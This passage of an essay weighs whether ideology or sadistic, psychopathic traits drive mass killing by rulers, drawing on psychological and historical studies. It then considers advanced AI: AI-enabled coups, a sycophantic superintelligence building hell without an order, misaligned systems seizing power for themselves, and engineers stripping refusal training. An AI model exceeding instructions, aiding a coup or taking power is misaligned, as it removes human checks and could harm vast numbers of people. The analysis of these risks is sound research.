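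More recent evidence shows that threats also affect the timing of mass killing. In *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing*, Chesler and Verdeja (2025) examined seven kinds of event, including protests, coups and killings by rebels, in all countries from 1989 to 2017. Battlefield defeats and coups were the strongest triggers, especially in autocracies. But most governments do not respond to a defeat by massacring civilians, and the defeat itself does not explain why some do.

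### Deaths and near misses

A leader's effect is hard to measure because leaders usually lose power for a reason. If killing stops after a coup, the coup may have removed a murderous ruler, or the same crisis may have caused both the killing and the coup. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who had died in office of illness or accident since 1945. The timing of such deaths is close to random, so if countries change course after them more than they normally would, the leader must have made a difference. Jones and Olken found that economic growth did change, mainly in autocracies.

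In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken compared assassinations with attempts that failed. Whether such an attack succeeds is largely luck. On 8 November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Countries whose leader survived therefore show what would probably have happened in the others if the assassin had failed. Countries where an assassin killed an autocrat were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than those where the attempt failed. The effects on war were more mixed.

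No published study seems to have applied this method to mass killing, and the small number of cases would make that difficult. In Kim's data, a mass killing begins in about 0.6 per cent of country-years. If we followed 57 countries for five years after their leader's death, we would expect fewer than two onsets, too few to compare with the five years before. Researchers could check whether ongoing killings stop when the leader dies, as historians do with Stalin and Mao, but few rulers have died during a mass killing. A clear result would show that the leader mattered, but not which of his qualities did.

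### The missing measure

Researchers would need data on both belief and cruelty in the same rulers to separate their effects. The data on belief are crude. Bastian Herre's *Identifying Ideologues* (2023) classifies the economic ideology of political leaders since 1945 as left, right or centre, but does not measure how certain they were or whom they thought it right to kill. Other datasets record leaders' careers, including whether they fought as rebels. Experts have rated some politicians' personalities, but not those of the rulers in the mass killing studies.

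The statistical case for ideology is stronger than the case for sadism, partly because researchers have tried to measure only ideology. No dataset measures rulers' sadism directly, so nobody can tell whether sadistic rulers are more likely than others to adopt exclusionary doctrines. If they are, some of the effect that Harff and Kim found for ideology is really an effect of sadism.

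## Whether people with dark traits join and lead extremist movements

Psychologists have measured dark traits in survey respondents, prisoners and a few politicians. Their work bears on four claims that people often run together:

- people with dark traits are more likely to support political violence;
- they are more likely to join a movement that uses it;
- once they are members, they are more likely to rise to the top;
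- membership makes people crueller than they were when they joined.

Any of these could be true without the others. A movement might attract fairly ordinary young men, promote the most ruthless of them and brutalise the rest. Its recruits would then look normal on a personality test, but its leaders and veterans would not.

### Support for violence in surveys

Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, combined 127 studies from democratic countries. In six samples, covering 6,462 people, researchers had measured both willingness to take part in political violence and the dark triad, which is the dark tetrad without sadism. The correlation between them was 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.33. The correlation between psychopathy and approval of violence was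 0.19, but this came from only two samples, whose results differed so much that the true value could be zero.

With a correlation of 0.20, about 282 of the 500 people with the darkest traits in a group of 1,000 would be in the half more willing to use violence, compared with 218 of the other 500. Someone with darker traits than 98 per cent of people would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of being among the 1 per cent most willing. Both calculations assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Dark traits therefore matter, but they are a poor way to identify the individuals most willing to use violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues also note that fewer than 1 per cent of people with radical views ever act on them.

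Beliefs and group feeling correlated more strongly with willingness to use violence. The correlation was 0.36 for thinking that one's group is worse off than others, 0.37 for thinking it superior, and 0.43 for commitment to a cause. These figures are somewhat weaker evidence for the role of ideology than they appear, because asking people how committed they are to a cause is close to asking what they would do for it, so the two answers would go together anyway.

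More recent surveys have found similar patterns. *New research connects dark personality traits with political violence in multiple countries* (Dolan, 2024) describes two studies by Alessandro Nai and Elizabeth Young. In the larger one, more than 10,000 people in five countries read an invented news story about a political attack, which varied from a punch to a shooting, and said how much they supported it. Support was low overall but higher among people who scored low on honesty and humility, especially in Australia and the United States. In the other study, of Americans only, psychopathy was a particularly strong predictor of support.

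Few of these studies measured sadism. One that did was Marija Čolić and Janko Međedović's survey of 540 adults, which Petrova (2026) reports in *Psychologists identify the dark traits behind an extremist mindset*. Of the four dark traits, sadism best predicted whether people advocated violence for a cause. Sadistic respondents were also more likely to justify violence by appealing to God or another higher power. We would expect this if cruel people look for doctrines that permit cruelty. But respondents answered all the questions at about the same time, so the survey cannot show whether the cruelty or the belief came first. The sample was also disproportionately young, educated and female.

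Tomislav Pavlović and his colleagues found that support for violence was highest among people who had dark traits and also thought their group was deprived, according to PsyPost's *Dark personality traits and feelings of deprivation predict support for political violence* (2021).

Some people admit to sadism in questionnaires, and their answers predict how they behave in a laboratory. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness* cites experiments in which people with high sadism scores were more likely than others to enjoy killing insects and to attack someone who had done nothing to them.

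### Who joins

In the 1970s several writers assumed that terrorists were psychopaths. *Reviewing the links between violent extremism and personality, personality disorders, and psychopathy* (Corner, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea mainly to popular culture and a wish to find a disorder behind terrible acts. Many of the studies that supported it did not use rigorous clinical diagnosis.

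Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022), in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, estimate that 17.4 per cent of people involved in terrorism had a diagnosed mental disorder at some point in their lives, compared with about 29 per cent of the general population. *Systematic Review of Mental Health Problems and Violent Extremism* gives a similar rate of confirmed diagnoses, 14.4 per cent among 1,705 people, but the rates in individual samples ranged from zero to 57 per cent. Many researchers had to rely on press and court reports, which may not mention a diagnosis. Sarma and colleagues rated every study at high risk of bias.

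These figures are evidence against the idea that terrorists are mostly mad, but we can learn little from them about cruelty. Depression counts as a disorder but does not make anyone a sadist. A callous, manipulative man who functions well may never see a psychiatrist, and would then count as healthy.

A history of violence may be more informative. *More Alike Than Unlike* (Stefanska, 2026) compared violent and non-violent offenders among 163 men imprisoned in England and Wales for terrorism or other extremist crimes. The violent offenders more often had a record of earlier violence and attitudes that favoured it, while major mental disorders were more common among the non-violent offenders. This fits Zarqawi, who was violent before he was religious. Because all 163 men were already extremist offenders, the comparison helps explain which extremists turned violent, but not who joined extremist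 movements.

### An advertisement for a prison study

A better way to study joining is to offer people something to join and see who volunteers. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland did this to test the Stanford prison experiment, whose organisers had recruited young men through a newspaper advertisement and blamed the guards' cruelty on the situation. In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, an earlier version of *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland asked whether the advertisement had attracted a particular kind of person.

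Carnahan and McFarland advertised in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, using almost the same wording as the Stanford prison experiment and offering men $70 a day to take part in "a psychological study of prison life". Other newspapers carried a version without the words "of prison life". Everyone who replied filled in personality questionnaires, but no prison study took place. After excluding men with a personal or family history of mental illness or crime, or repeated antisocial behaviour, the researchers were left with 30 applicants for the prison study and 61 for the other.

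The applicants for the prison study scored higher than the men who answered the neutral advertisement on aggression, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and the wish for some groups to dominate others, and lower on empathy and altruism. The differences were fairly small, from about a quarter of a point for empathy to two-thirds of a point for aggression on a five-point scale. Using only the questionnaires, a statistical model correctly identified 57 of the 61 men in the neutral group, but only 16 of the 30 prison study applicants. The other 14 resembled the neutral group and may just have wanted the money.

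The applicants might have been presenting themselves as tough enough for a prison. To check this, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to fill in the questionnaire as if they were applying. These students' answers did not depend on which advertisement they had seen.

Self-selection cannot explain everything that happened at Stanford, because the experimenters assigned the roles of guard and prisoner at random. The two groups should therefore have had similar personalities, yet only the guards had a chance to abuse anyone. The original organisers, Craig Haney and Philip Zimbardo, criticised the new study in 2009. McFarland and Carnahan replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009) that they still valued the original experiment but that it neglected how people choose situations and how organisations choose people.

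Their real-life example was Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused prisoners in 2003. Two ringleaders, Charles Graner and Ivan Frederick, had been prison guards at home, and their commander testified that they had asked to work in the block where the abuse took place. But the example is weak evidence for a general rule, because it covers only two men, both already known to be abusers when it was chosen.

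### Students, prisoners and party members

None of the people in these studies is much like a member of the Nazi Party or the Khmer Rouge. Students risk nothing by endorsing violence on a questionnaire, but people who joined the Bolsheviks before 1917 risked exile to Siberia. That risk would have put off many who only wanted to hurt someone or get rich. Imprisoned extremists in democracies did take a risk, but researchers meet them only after they have been caught. Studies of them therefore leave out the dead and the most successful members, and the prisoners may give answers meant to please a parole board.

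Joining a movement also becomes less risky and more rewarding once it has won power. A terrorist in a democracy breaks with nearly everyone around him, but people who join a ruling party can hope for a job. In Germany, well over a million people joined the Nazi Party in the first months after Hitler became chancellor, and older members mocked them as opportunists. Self-interested people with dark traits should prefer to join at this stage. If so, a study of early members would miss many of them. Researchers have little evidence about the personalities of people who joined more recent movements either. The Islamic State's entry forms, for example, had no questions about personality.

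### Callous officers and unwanted sadists

Psychologists have seldom tested people who killed or tortured for a state. The largest such study is Hare, Rocuant-Salinas and colleagues (2022), *Psychopathy and crimes against humanity*. Its subjects were army and police officers in a Chilean prison who had committed atrocities under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship (1973–1990). Clinicians rated each man on the 20-item Psychopathy Checklist, which has a maximum score of 40. El Ciudadano's *New Study Reveals High Psychopathic Traits Among 101 Convicted Human Rights Violators* reports that the 101 men, who made up 84 per cent of the prison's population, scored 21.06 on average.

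This was about the same as the average for ordinary criminals and far above that for the general public, but well below 30, a common threshold for calling someone a psychopath. Unusually, the officers scored extremely high for manipulation and lack of feeling but relatively low for impulsiveness and a history of antisocial behaviour. Most ordinary criminals with similar totals have more chaotic lives.

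These scores may partly reflect the men's crimes rather than their earlier characters. A clinician who knows that an officer tortured prisoners has a reason to rate him callous. An officer who still believes he was saving Chile from communism will show no remorse, which also raises his score. The ratings were made decades after the crimes, so they can't show what the men were like when they enlisted. The checklist also doesn't measure whether the men enjoyed what they did.

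The officers' low scores for impulsiveness may reflect how armies and police forces choose their men. Martha Huggins, Mika Haritos-Fatouros and Philip Zimbardo interviewed Brazilian police torturers and killers for *Violence Workers* (2002) and found no evidence that they had been sadists or mentally ill beforehand. In *The Lucifer Effect* (2007), Zimbardo wrote that trainers weeded sadists out, because a man who enjoys causing pain is hard to control and forgets that he is supposed to get a confession. The instructions to interrogators at S-21 and the SS court's condemnation of Täubner reflect a similar preference.

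Zimbardo had spent his career arguing that situations matter more than personality, and former torturers have an interest in describing themselves as professionals. Dirlewanger's case also shows that an organisation may keep a sadist when he is useful. Even so, it makes sense that a police chief would prefer subordinates who feel nothing to ones who enjoy the violence too much. Sarma and colleagues note signs that mental disorder is more common among terrorists who act alone. Screening by groups might also help explain this, since no recruiter has had the chance to turn these people away.

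### The Nuremberg inkblots

Before the Nuremberg trial, the Allies held many of the surviving Nazi leaders in one prison, which gave psychologists a chance to study such a group that they have never had again. In 1945 and 1946 the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the prisoners the Rorschach test, in which a person describes what he sees in inkblots. Kelley thought that people with similar personalities could be found in any country, often in business or politics. But Gilbert saw serious abnormalities, and in a 1948 article he described Hermann Göring as an "amiable psychopath".

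Florence Miale and Michael Selzer took Gilbert's side in *The Nuremberg Mind* (1975), after examining 16 of the records. But they knew whose records they were reading. A judge who knows that Göring saw a particular animal in an inkblot can easily find something sinister in the animal. In 1976 the psychologist Molly Harrower removed the names from some of the records, mixed them with records from clergymen and psychiatric patients, and gave them all to experts on the test. The experts could not tell which ones came from Nazis.

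In *The Quest for the Nazi Personality* (1995), Harrower and three colleagues returned to the records and added those of nearly 200 lower-ranking Nazis. They found no single personality that the leaders shared, which counts against the idea that one recognisable type of monster ran the regime.

The Nuremberg Rorschach results are weaker evidence that the leaders had no dark traits, because the Rorschach is bad at detecting them. In 2010 James Wood and colleagues combined studies of offenders and found that Rorschach scores barely distinguished psychopaths from other offenders. Experts using the test would probably not have identified psychopaths at Nuremberg either. Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels had also killed themselves before anyone could test them.

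### Ratings of dictators

Psychologists have assessed dictators by asking other people to answer questionnaires about them. For *Was Saddam Hussein Like Adolf Hitler?* (2007), Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal had eleven Iraqis who had lived under Saddam answer a questionnaire about him that covered personality disorders, and compared the results with academic specialists' answers about Hitler. In 2009 a South Korean psychiatrist answered the questionnaire about Kim Jong-il, the ruler of North Korea. Coolidge and Segal concluded that all three men had features of the same six disorders, including the sadistic, paranoid, antisocial and narcissistic ones.

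These ratings are circular in the same way as the wartime and later diagnoses of Hitler, because every rater knew what the rulers had done. Adding more raters would not fix this, since they would know it too.

In *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (2020), Nai and Emre Toros used a larger group, comparing experts' ratings of 14 autocratic leaders with those of well over a hundred other politicians who had stood in recent elections. The experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and higher on the dark triad. This comparison at least includes leaders who had done nothing terrible, but the experts knew which ones were autocrats, and many of the experts probably disliked autocracy. Few of the leaders had a record like Saddam's, and the ratings did not cover sadism.

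Judgements made before the worst crimes avoid some of this bias. In January 1923 Lenin dictated a note saying that Stalin was "too rude" and that the party should replace him as general secretary with someone more patient, more loyal and less capricious. Lenin had worked with Stalin for years and could not have been influenced by the Great Terror, so his opinion is better evidence than a modern questionnaire. But he described a disagreeable colleague and did not mention any pleasure in cruelty. By contrast, people who had known Pol Pot mostly remembered him as gentle.

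Studies of ordinary workplaces only modestly support the claim that dark traits help people rise. Karen Landay and colleagues, in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less likely to lead well. Their advantage in becoming leaders may be larger in a revolutionary party, where members cannot sue rivals for slander and those who lose a power struggle may be shot.

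### Whether membership makes people crueller

The training of torturers in Greece under the military junta of 1967–74 is one of the best-documented examples of an organisation making people crueller. Haritos-Fatouros, who studied it, describes how instructors beat and humiliated young conscripts, then had them guard prisoners, watch others torture them, and finally take part. Lieutenant Gnade, whom Browning describes as avoiding killing at first and later enjoying it, changed in a similar way without such training.

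Personality tests taken before and after joining would be better evidence. No extremist movement has allowed this, but Joshua Jackson and colleagues did it with young German men for *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012). Men who chose military service were already less agreeable at school than those who chose civilian service. The gap was wider after training and remained five years later, so selection and change both occurred, in the same direction. Becoming less agreeable is far from becoming a sadist, but a murderous movement could have much larger effects than a peacetime army, which does not ask its recruits to shoot children.

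According to The Psychologist, Carnahan and McFarland suggested that people with similar dispositions may also weaken each other's restraint once they are together. If a few aggressive men join the same unit, for example, each sees that the others do not object to aggression.

Whole societies may have a comparable effect. Ingo Zettler and colleagues, in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in "dark" personality across countries and US states* (2025), used questionnaires from almost two million people. Average dark trait scores were somewhat higher in places that had had more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about twenty years earlier. Respondents had chosen to take an online personality test, and the places differed in many other ways, so the conditions may not have caused the traits. If they did, a regime that spreads violence and corruption could also produce some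 of its future recruits.

### When cruel people choose a doctrine

If malevolent leaders tend to choose doctrines that suit them, ideology can look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 1,000 leaders take power, and 100 of them are malevolent. Whatever their ideology, 10 per cent of the malevolent leaders and 1 per cent of the others start a mass killing. But 50 per cent of the malevolent leaders adopt an exclusionary ideology, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

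In this example, about 4.2 per cent of the 140 leaders with such an ideology start a mass killing, compared with about 1.5 per cent of the other 860. A researcher without data on personality would conclude that ideology nearly triples the risk, although it has no effect.

The same mistake can happen in reverse. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 leaders, only ideology matters, and 10 per cent of those with an exclusionary ideology start a mass killing, compared with 1 per cent of those without one. The rate is then 5.5 per cent among malevolent leaders and 1.9 per cent among the others, so a biographer who compared their characters would blame malevolence even though it had no effect.

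The example assumes that malevolent leaders are five times as likely as other leaders to adopt such an ideology. Surveys find a much weaker link between dark traits and extremist attitudes, though leaders may differ from survey respondents. Even with this assumption, the example produces a smaller gap than Kim estimated. Kim's estimate was that revolutionary leaders with an exclusionary ideology had about four times the odds of starting a mass killing that other revolutionary leaders had. Selection by personality is therefore unlikely to explain all of ideology's apparent effect, but Kim's estimates are too uncertain to rule this out.

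Selection also does not explain whom a malevolent leader kills, because a cruel man in Germany in 1920 could have joined any of several movements with different enemies.

Doctrine can also make its followers appear to have dark traits. A psychologist who first tested a man like Duch after he had spent years in the party could easily mistake some of what the party had taught him for his original temperament.

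## Which source of cruelty matters more in a ruler with advanced AI

No dictator has killed millions of people by himself. Hitler needed policemen to carry out shootings and clerks to schedule trains, and Stalin needed a troika in every region to sentence people. If AI systems could do this work, a ruler would have less need for a doctrine that persuades people to take part, and his private wishes would matter more.

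### Ruling without willing subordinates

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. They focus on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler whose AI systems could replace these people would no longer face that check. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Nobody has yet taken over a country this way, so the argument is a forecast.

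Doctrine helped past rulers recruit killers and gave the killers an excuse. Even after years of propaganda, between 10 and 20 per cent of the men in Battalion 101 avoided killing, and many of the others drank heavily. Himmler felt he had to tell his senior officers that exterminating the Jews was a duty. A ruler would not have to persuade an AI system that simply carries out instructions. Leader Maynard's claim that mass killing always requires a justification depends largely on many people having to take part, so it would be much weaker for a ruler who needed hardly anyone.

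Subordinates' own motives also made many campaigns worse. Officials in Omsk kept asking for higher execution quotas, and Chinese officials reported false harvest figures and then took the peasants' grain. AI systems with no career to advance and no fear of arrest might do neither. They might also have told Mao promptly how many people were starving, but his response would still have depended on whether he cared.

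Some organisations restrained sadists for practical reasons. The SS court condemned Täubner's cruelty partly because it threatened discipline and secrecy. A ruler served by machines would not need to maintain discipline among human subordinates, so he could indulge his cruelty at less risk.

AI systems could still go beyond their instructions. Althaus and co-authors imagine an extremely sycophantic superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, that serves a religious fanatic. The fanatic expects heaven and hell to exist, so the AI builds both without waiting for an order. The scenario is speculative, but Greiser and other Nazi officials did something similar when they guessed what Hitler would want and competed to provide it.

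The argument assumes that the AI is intent-aligned, meaning it tries to do what the person it serves wants. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* doubts that a plotter could count on this. The plotter would have to trust his AI systems to seize power for him and could not easily use people to control them, so misaligned systems could take power for themselves. Developers might also train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. The plotter would then need engineers to remove the restriction and might use a doctrine to win them over, but he would have to persuade a few dozen people instead of an army.

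### The case for fearing the fanatic

A selfish ruler may eventually have all he wants, but a fanatic may feel he has failed as long as one heretic is still teaching somewhere. Althaus and co-authors suggest that if people could settle space, most egoists would be happy with a galaxy or two, since distant galaxies would do nothing for them. Someone who believes that his doctrine should govern everyone would have a reason to want every galaxy.

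Fanatics are also harder to bargain with. Other powers might persuade a sadistic ruler to release his prisoners by offering him something he wanted more. Althaus and co-authors think malevolent people are generally easier to make such deals with, because their aims tend to be self-centred and opportunistic. No such deal could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews, since Nazi doctrine demanded that the Jews disappear. Fanatics can also object to a wide range of things. Aimen Dean, a former al-Qaeda member who became a British spy, recalled that his religious study group in Saudi Arabia banned the cartoon *The Smurfs* because it believed the show promoted witchcraft and sexual freedom. A ruler with such beliefs and powerful AI could forbid most of what other people value.

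This inflexibility makes war more likely. People whom a fanatic considers evil will probably believe his threats but have little reason to trust his promises to leave them alone, so they may prefer to fight before he grows stronger. As Althaus and co-authors note, malevolent rulers have much the same problem, because people don't trust known liars.

The argument about permanence is stronger. Someone who is absolutely certain has no reason to leave a question open for later generations. In the past this mattered less because dictators died. Khrushchev rejected part of Stalin's doctrine within three years of Stalin's death, and Deng dropped Mao's emphasis on class struggle. Advanced technology might extend a ruler's life indefinitely or run a copy of his brain on a computer. He could also instruct AI systems to enforce his doctrine after his death. The result would be value lock-in, in which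 one set of values controls the future and nobody can revise it.

AI surveillance could make such a regime very hard to overthrow from within. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed Hitler and Pol Pot. Foreign armies might not remove this regime either. North Korea has an economy of about $30 billion, but its nuclear weapons have helped deter intervention. A fanatic could therefore do lasting harm without conquering the world.

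A would-be ruler would first have to gain control of the AI, and followers willing to die for him could help. Most fanatical rulers came to power through coups or revolutions. But AI could also make coups possible with little violence, which would help ambitious people without followers. Althaus and co-authors concede that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but worry more about what such people would do after one succeeded.

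Fanaticism can also make it harder to become a ruler with advanced AI. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme suffered partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics". The three governments that Althaus and co-authors consider clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, control about 0.5 per cent of the world's GDP. They are unlikely to build the best AI, though they might steal it. A fanatic who already worked in a leading AI project or a powerful government would not have this problem.

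### The case for fearing the malevolent ruler

A fanatic may have no further use for suffering once his enemies have died or converted, whereas a sadist has a reason to keep his victims alive. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AI and technology that made them immortal. Once either man controlled the world, nobody could restrain whatever sadistic tendencies he had.

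Malevolent people may also be good at reaching positions of power. A revolutionary usually spends years building a party and fighting, and Kim found that the revolutionary leaders who succeed are unusually dangerous. The head of an AI company or an army can rise through an ordinary career, which rewards ambition and skill at managing people more than devotion to a cause. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that people with dark traits are overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, although the evidence that these traits help people rise is modest. They worry most about people who are callous and manipulative but have good self-control, which roughly describes the officers in the Chilean prison study.

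Such people are difficult to recognise even in person. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, trusted Hitler for far too long. His successor, Winston Churchill, said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. President Truman also thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann admit that politicians may say such things to please an ally. Still, if experienced statesmen can misjudge a dictator, a company board could make the same mistake about a charming executive.

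An adviser could appeal to scripture to restrain a religious ruler but would have no comparable argument for a sadist without a creed. Christianity and Islam both teach that only God may create hell and send people there, so most believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous. Religious restraint is unreliable, however. Maqdisi argued with Zarqawi from the texts they shared and failed to change his mind, and the Islamic State's rules against torturing slaves for pleasure gave the slaves little protection.

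Sadism may have a limit that retribution lacks. A sadist who only wants to watch people suffer can watch only so many of them, and he might be satisfied by a convincing simulation in which nobody suffered, which would not satisfy a man who wanted the guilty to get what they deserved. But some sadists might insist on real victims, or enjoy knowing that millions were in pain even without watching them.

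Althaus and Baumann think that extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than personality has, and could also be the greater danger in future. They concentrated on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability. That is a reason to study malevolence, but it doesn't show that malevolence is the larger threat. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, also says in its short profile *Risks from malevolent actors* that it is unclear how large the problem is compared with others, and that very few people have worked on it.

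### Why one ruler may have both

Althaus and co-authors expect the most dangerous rulers to be both fanatical and malevolent. In their account, a narcissist may invent a doctrine, or remake an old one, with himself as its prophet. Machiavellian and psychopathic traits then help him defeat rivals who hesitate to betray or kill. The doctrine brings him devoted followers, who overlook his character because they think he is always right. It also lets him enjoy cruelty while thinking of himself as a good man.

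If AI replaced the followers, part of this explanation would no longer apply. A malevolent man who could seize power with machines would not need to preach a doctrine, so future tyrants might be less ideological than Hitler or Stalin. He could still adopt a doctrine out of vanity or to justify himself, and someone who already believed in one would still believe it after he no longer needed an army.

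### A survey about hell

A retributivist fanatic could want to prolong his enemies' suffering, just as a sadist would. To find out how many people hold extreme retributivist views, Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept only 1,084, about 35 per cent, for the analysis.

To stay in the sample, respondents had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. Their answers also had to be reasonably consistent. One question asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and a later one asked what proportion deserve unbearable pain for ever. The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers totalled more than 110 per cent (for example, 80 and 50 per cent). Setting the limit above 100 per cent left some room for arithmetic errors.

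The main question was whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering for ever. To be counted, respondents had to agree, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved such pain for ever. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14 per cent of respondents met all three conditions, compared with 19–25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When the first condition was instead agreement that there should be a system for making deserving people suffer for ever, the ranges were 8–11 per cent and 19–24 per cent respectively.

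In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed that people should create hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Some of those who agreed but did not meet all three may have thought of hell as a deterrent, and others may not have read the questions closely. Only 13 per cent of the original Pakistani sample had passed the checks. Stricter checks, which left 748 people across all six countries, gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

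The differences between countries are not very reliable. The researchers recruited the British and American respondents through one online service and those in the other four countries through another, so the gap may partly reflect who uses each service. None of the samples was representative.

Wanting to create hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism and at 0.26–0.37 with several questions about fanaticism, such as whether society should always uphold the respondent's core principles even if others disagree. These results are compatible with both explanations of cruelty. The gap is too small to show that fanaticism matters more, especially since the fanaticism figures come from selected single questions and the sadism figure from a whole scale. Althaus and co-authors acknowledge that wanting to punish people forever is arguably itself fanatical, in which case some correlation with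 fanaticism is unsurprising.

Answers to such questions are weak evidence of what anyone would do. A respondent risks nothing by agreeing, and may be picturing a child murderer rather than a neighbour of another religion. Althaus and co-authors suspect that some people rushed and answered as if they had been asked whether they were for or against evil. But they argue that advanced AI could make carrying out such a wish almost as easy as answering a survey, because a ruler would only have to say what he wanted. That is a reason to take the answers more seriously than usual, but a ruler would still have time to reconsider after giving the order, and some would be horrified by what they saw.

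### Multiplying chance, scale and duration

A rough way to compare the two dangers is to multiply the chance that a ruler gains lasting control by the number of people he makes suffer and by how long they suffer. The result is the expected person-years of suffering. The numbers below are invented except 80 million, which is about 1 per cent of humanity, the smallest share that counted in the survey. A thousand years stands in for "for ever".

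| Ruler | Chance of lasting control | People suffering at once | Duration | Expected person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadist with a limited appetite | 2% | 1 million | 50 years | 1 million |
| Fanatic who wants his enemies dead | 1% | 80 million | 1 month | 67,000 |
| Fanatic who wants his enemies punished for ever | 1% | 80 million | 1,000 years | 800 million |
| Sadist with an unlimited appetite | 2% | 80 million | 1,000 years | 1.6 billion |

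With these numbers, the fanatic who punishes causes 800 times as much expected suffering as the sadist with a limited appetite, although he is half as likely to gain control. Even if that sadist were ten times as likely to gain control, the fanatic would still cause 80 times as much. But a fanatic who merely kills his enemies causes a fifteenth as much expected suffering as the same sadist. He would look much worse if we counted deaths, since a 1 per cent chance of 80 million deaths is 800,000 expected deaths.

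The comparison between fanatics and sadists depends mainly on whether the ruler's wish for suffering has a limit, and much less on which type is better at gaining power. If sadists have limited appetites, fanatics are the greater danger even if only about one in 860 of them wants eternal punishment. But if sadists want as many victims as possible for as long as possible, they become the greater danger.

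We have little historical evidence about this assumption. Dirlewanger could kill and torture only as many people as his men could reach, so we do not know whether he would have stopped at a million. Nor do we know whether the Nazis would have kept their enemies alive to punish them if that had required few resources. The regime mostly chose to kill them, which suggests that many fanatics fit the second row better than the third.

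A ruler who was both fanatical and sadistic could target tens of millions of people for ideological reasons and keep them alive to make them suffer. Even a fanatic who was not sadistic might keep finding new victims. In the French Terror and the Cultural Revolution, people competed to look loyal by denouncing others, and the category of enemies kept growing. This competition depends on human followers, so it might matter less under a ruler who relied on machines.

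The calculation leaves out happiness that people would otherwise have had. A fanatic who forbade most ways of life for a thousand years could do great harm without torturing anyone. Counting this lost happiness would make fanaticism look worse, because a sadist has no particular reason to care how people outside his prisons live.

### Is the concentration of power the real problem?

A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* blamed the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism on imbalances of power, and applied the same reasoning to AI. The commenter argued that the values of a powerful, benevolent AI may change later, and nobody has a proof that they won't. People can correct it against its will only if they have kept some power of their own. The commenter concluded that keeping a powerful agent benevolent is the same problem as keeping power spread out, and that it is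 a mistake to accept a great imbalance because the stronger side seems kind.

Althaus had argued earlier in the exchange that the values of the stronger side matter most, and that AI could make the imbalance of power almost unlimited. His example of a benign imbalance, American dominance after 1990, is poor evidence about a single ruler whom nobody could remove, because the United States had elections, courts and several presidents during those years. The commenter is probably right that the worst outcomes require concentrated power, but this does not explain why one all-powerful ruler would help people and another would torture them.

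Spreading power out has risks too. Evenly matched states may fight, and a fanatic could keep a small territory and do as he liked there. In practice, the two sides would support many of the same measures. Preventing AI-enabled coups and the theft of powerful models would keep power from cruel people, whether their cruelty came from doctrine or temperament, and make it harder for anyone else to rule alone.

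The same commenter argued that conquerors don't need an ideology, and that preventing the next Hitler would not prevent the next Genghis Khan. Althaus thinks a pure conqueror would be less dangerous in the long run, because he would have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and would be open to trade. That is plausible for a ruler who wants only obedience, but Leopold's greed was enough to kill vast numbers of people. AI could make human labour worthless to a ruler like him, who would then have no reason to enslave people but also no reason to feed them. If digital minds can suffer, he might exploit them as Leopold's agents exploited the Congolese.

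### Confident liberals and longtermists

People with humane aims can also become fanatics. Longtermism is the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the distant future. A longtermist who was certain that trillions of future lives depended on his success could excuse almost any crime that seemed to help. Liberal governments have done terrible things for causes they thought good, including the bombing of German and Japanese cities.

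Althaus and co-authors, who write as longtermists, accept that effective altruism, a movement many longtermists belong to, might become fanatical. This is one reason they would rather promote classical liberalism. Liberals can disagree about ultimate truths as long as they accept procedures such as elections and independent courts, which let a society correct its mistakes. But liberalism is safer only while these procedures survive, and a liberal who used AI to rule alone because he was sure voters would choose badly would have removed them.

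Calculations of expected suffering could become an excuse for war. Someone who took the table's figure of 800 million person-years literally might conclude that almost any war was justified if it kept a suspected fanatic away from advanced AI. Althaus and co-authors reject this conclusion and warn that trying to disempower fanatics regardless of the consequences would itself risk conflict.

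## Whether truthful AI advisors could weaken fanatical beliefs

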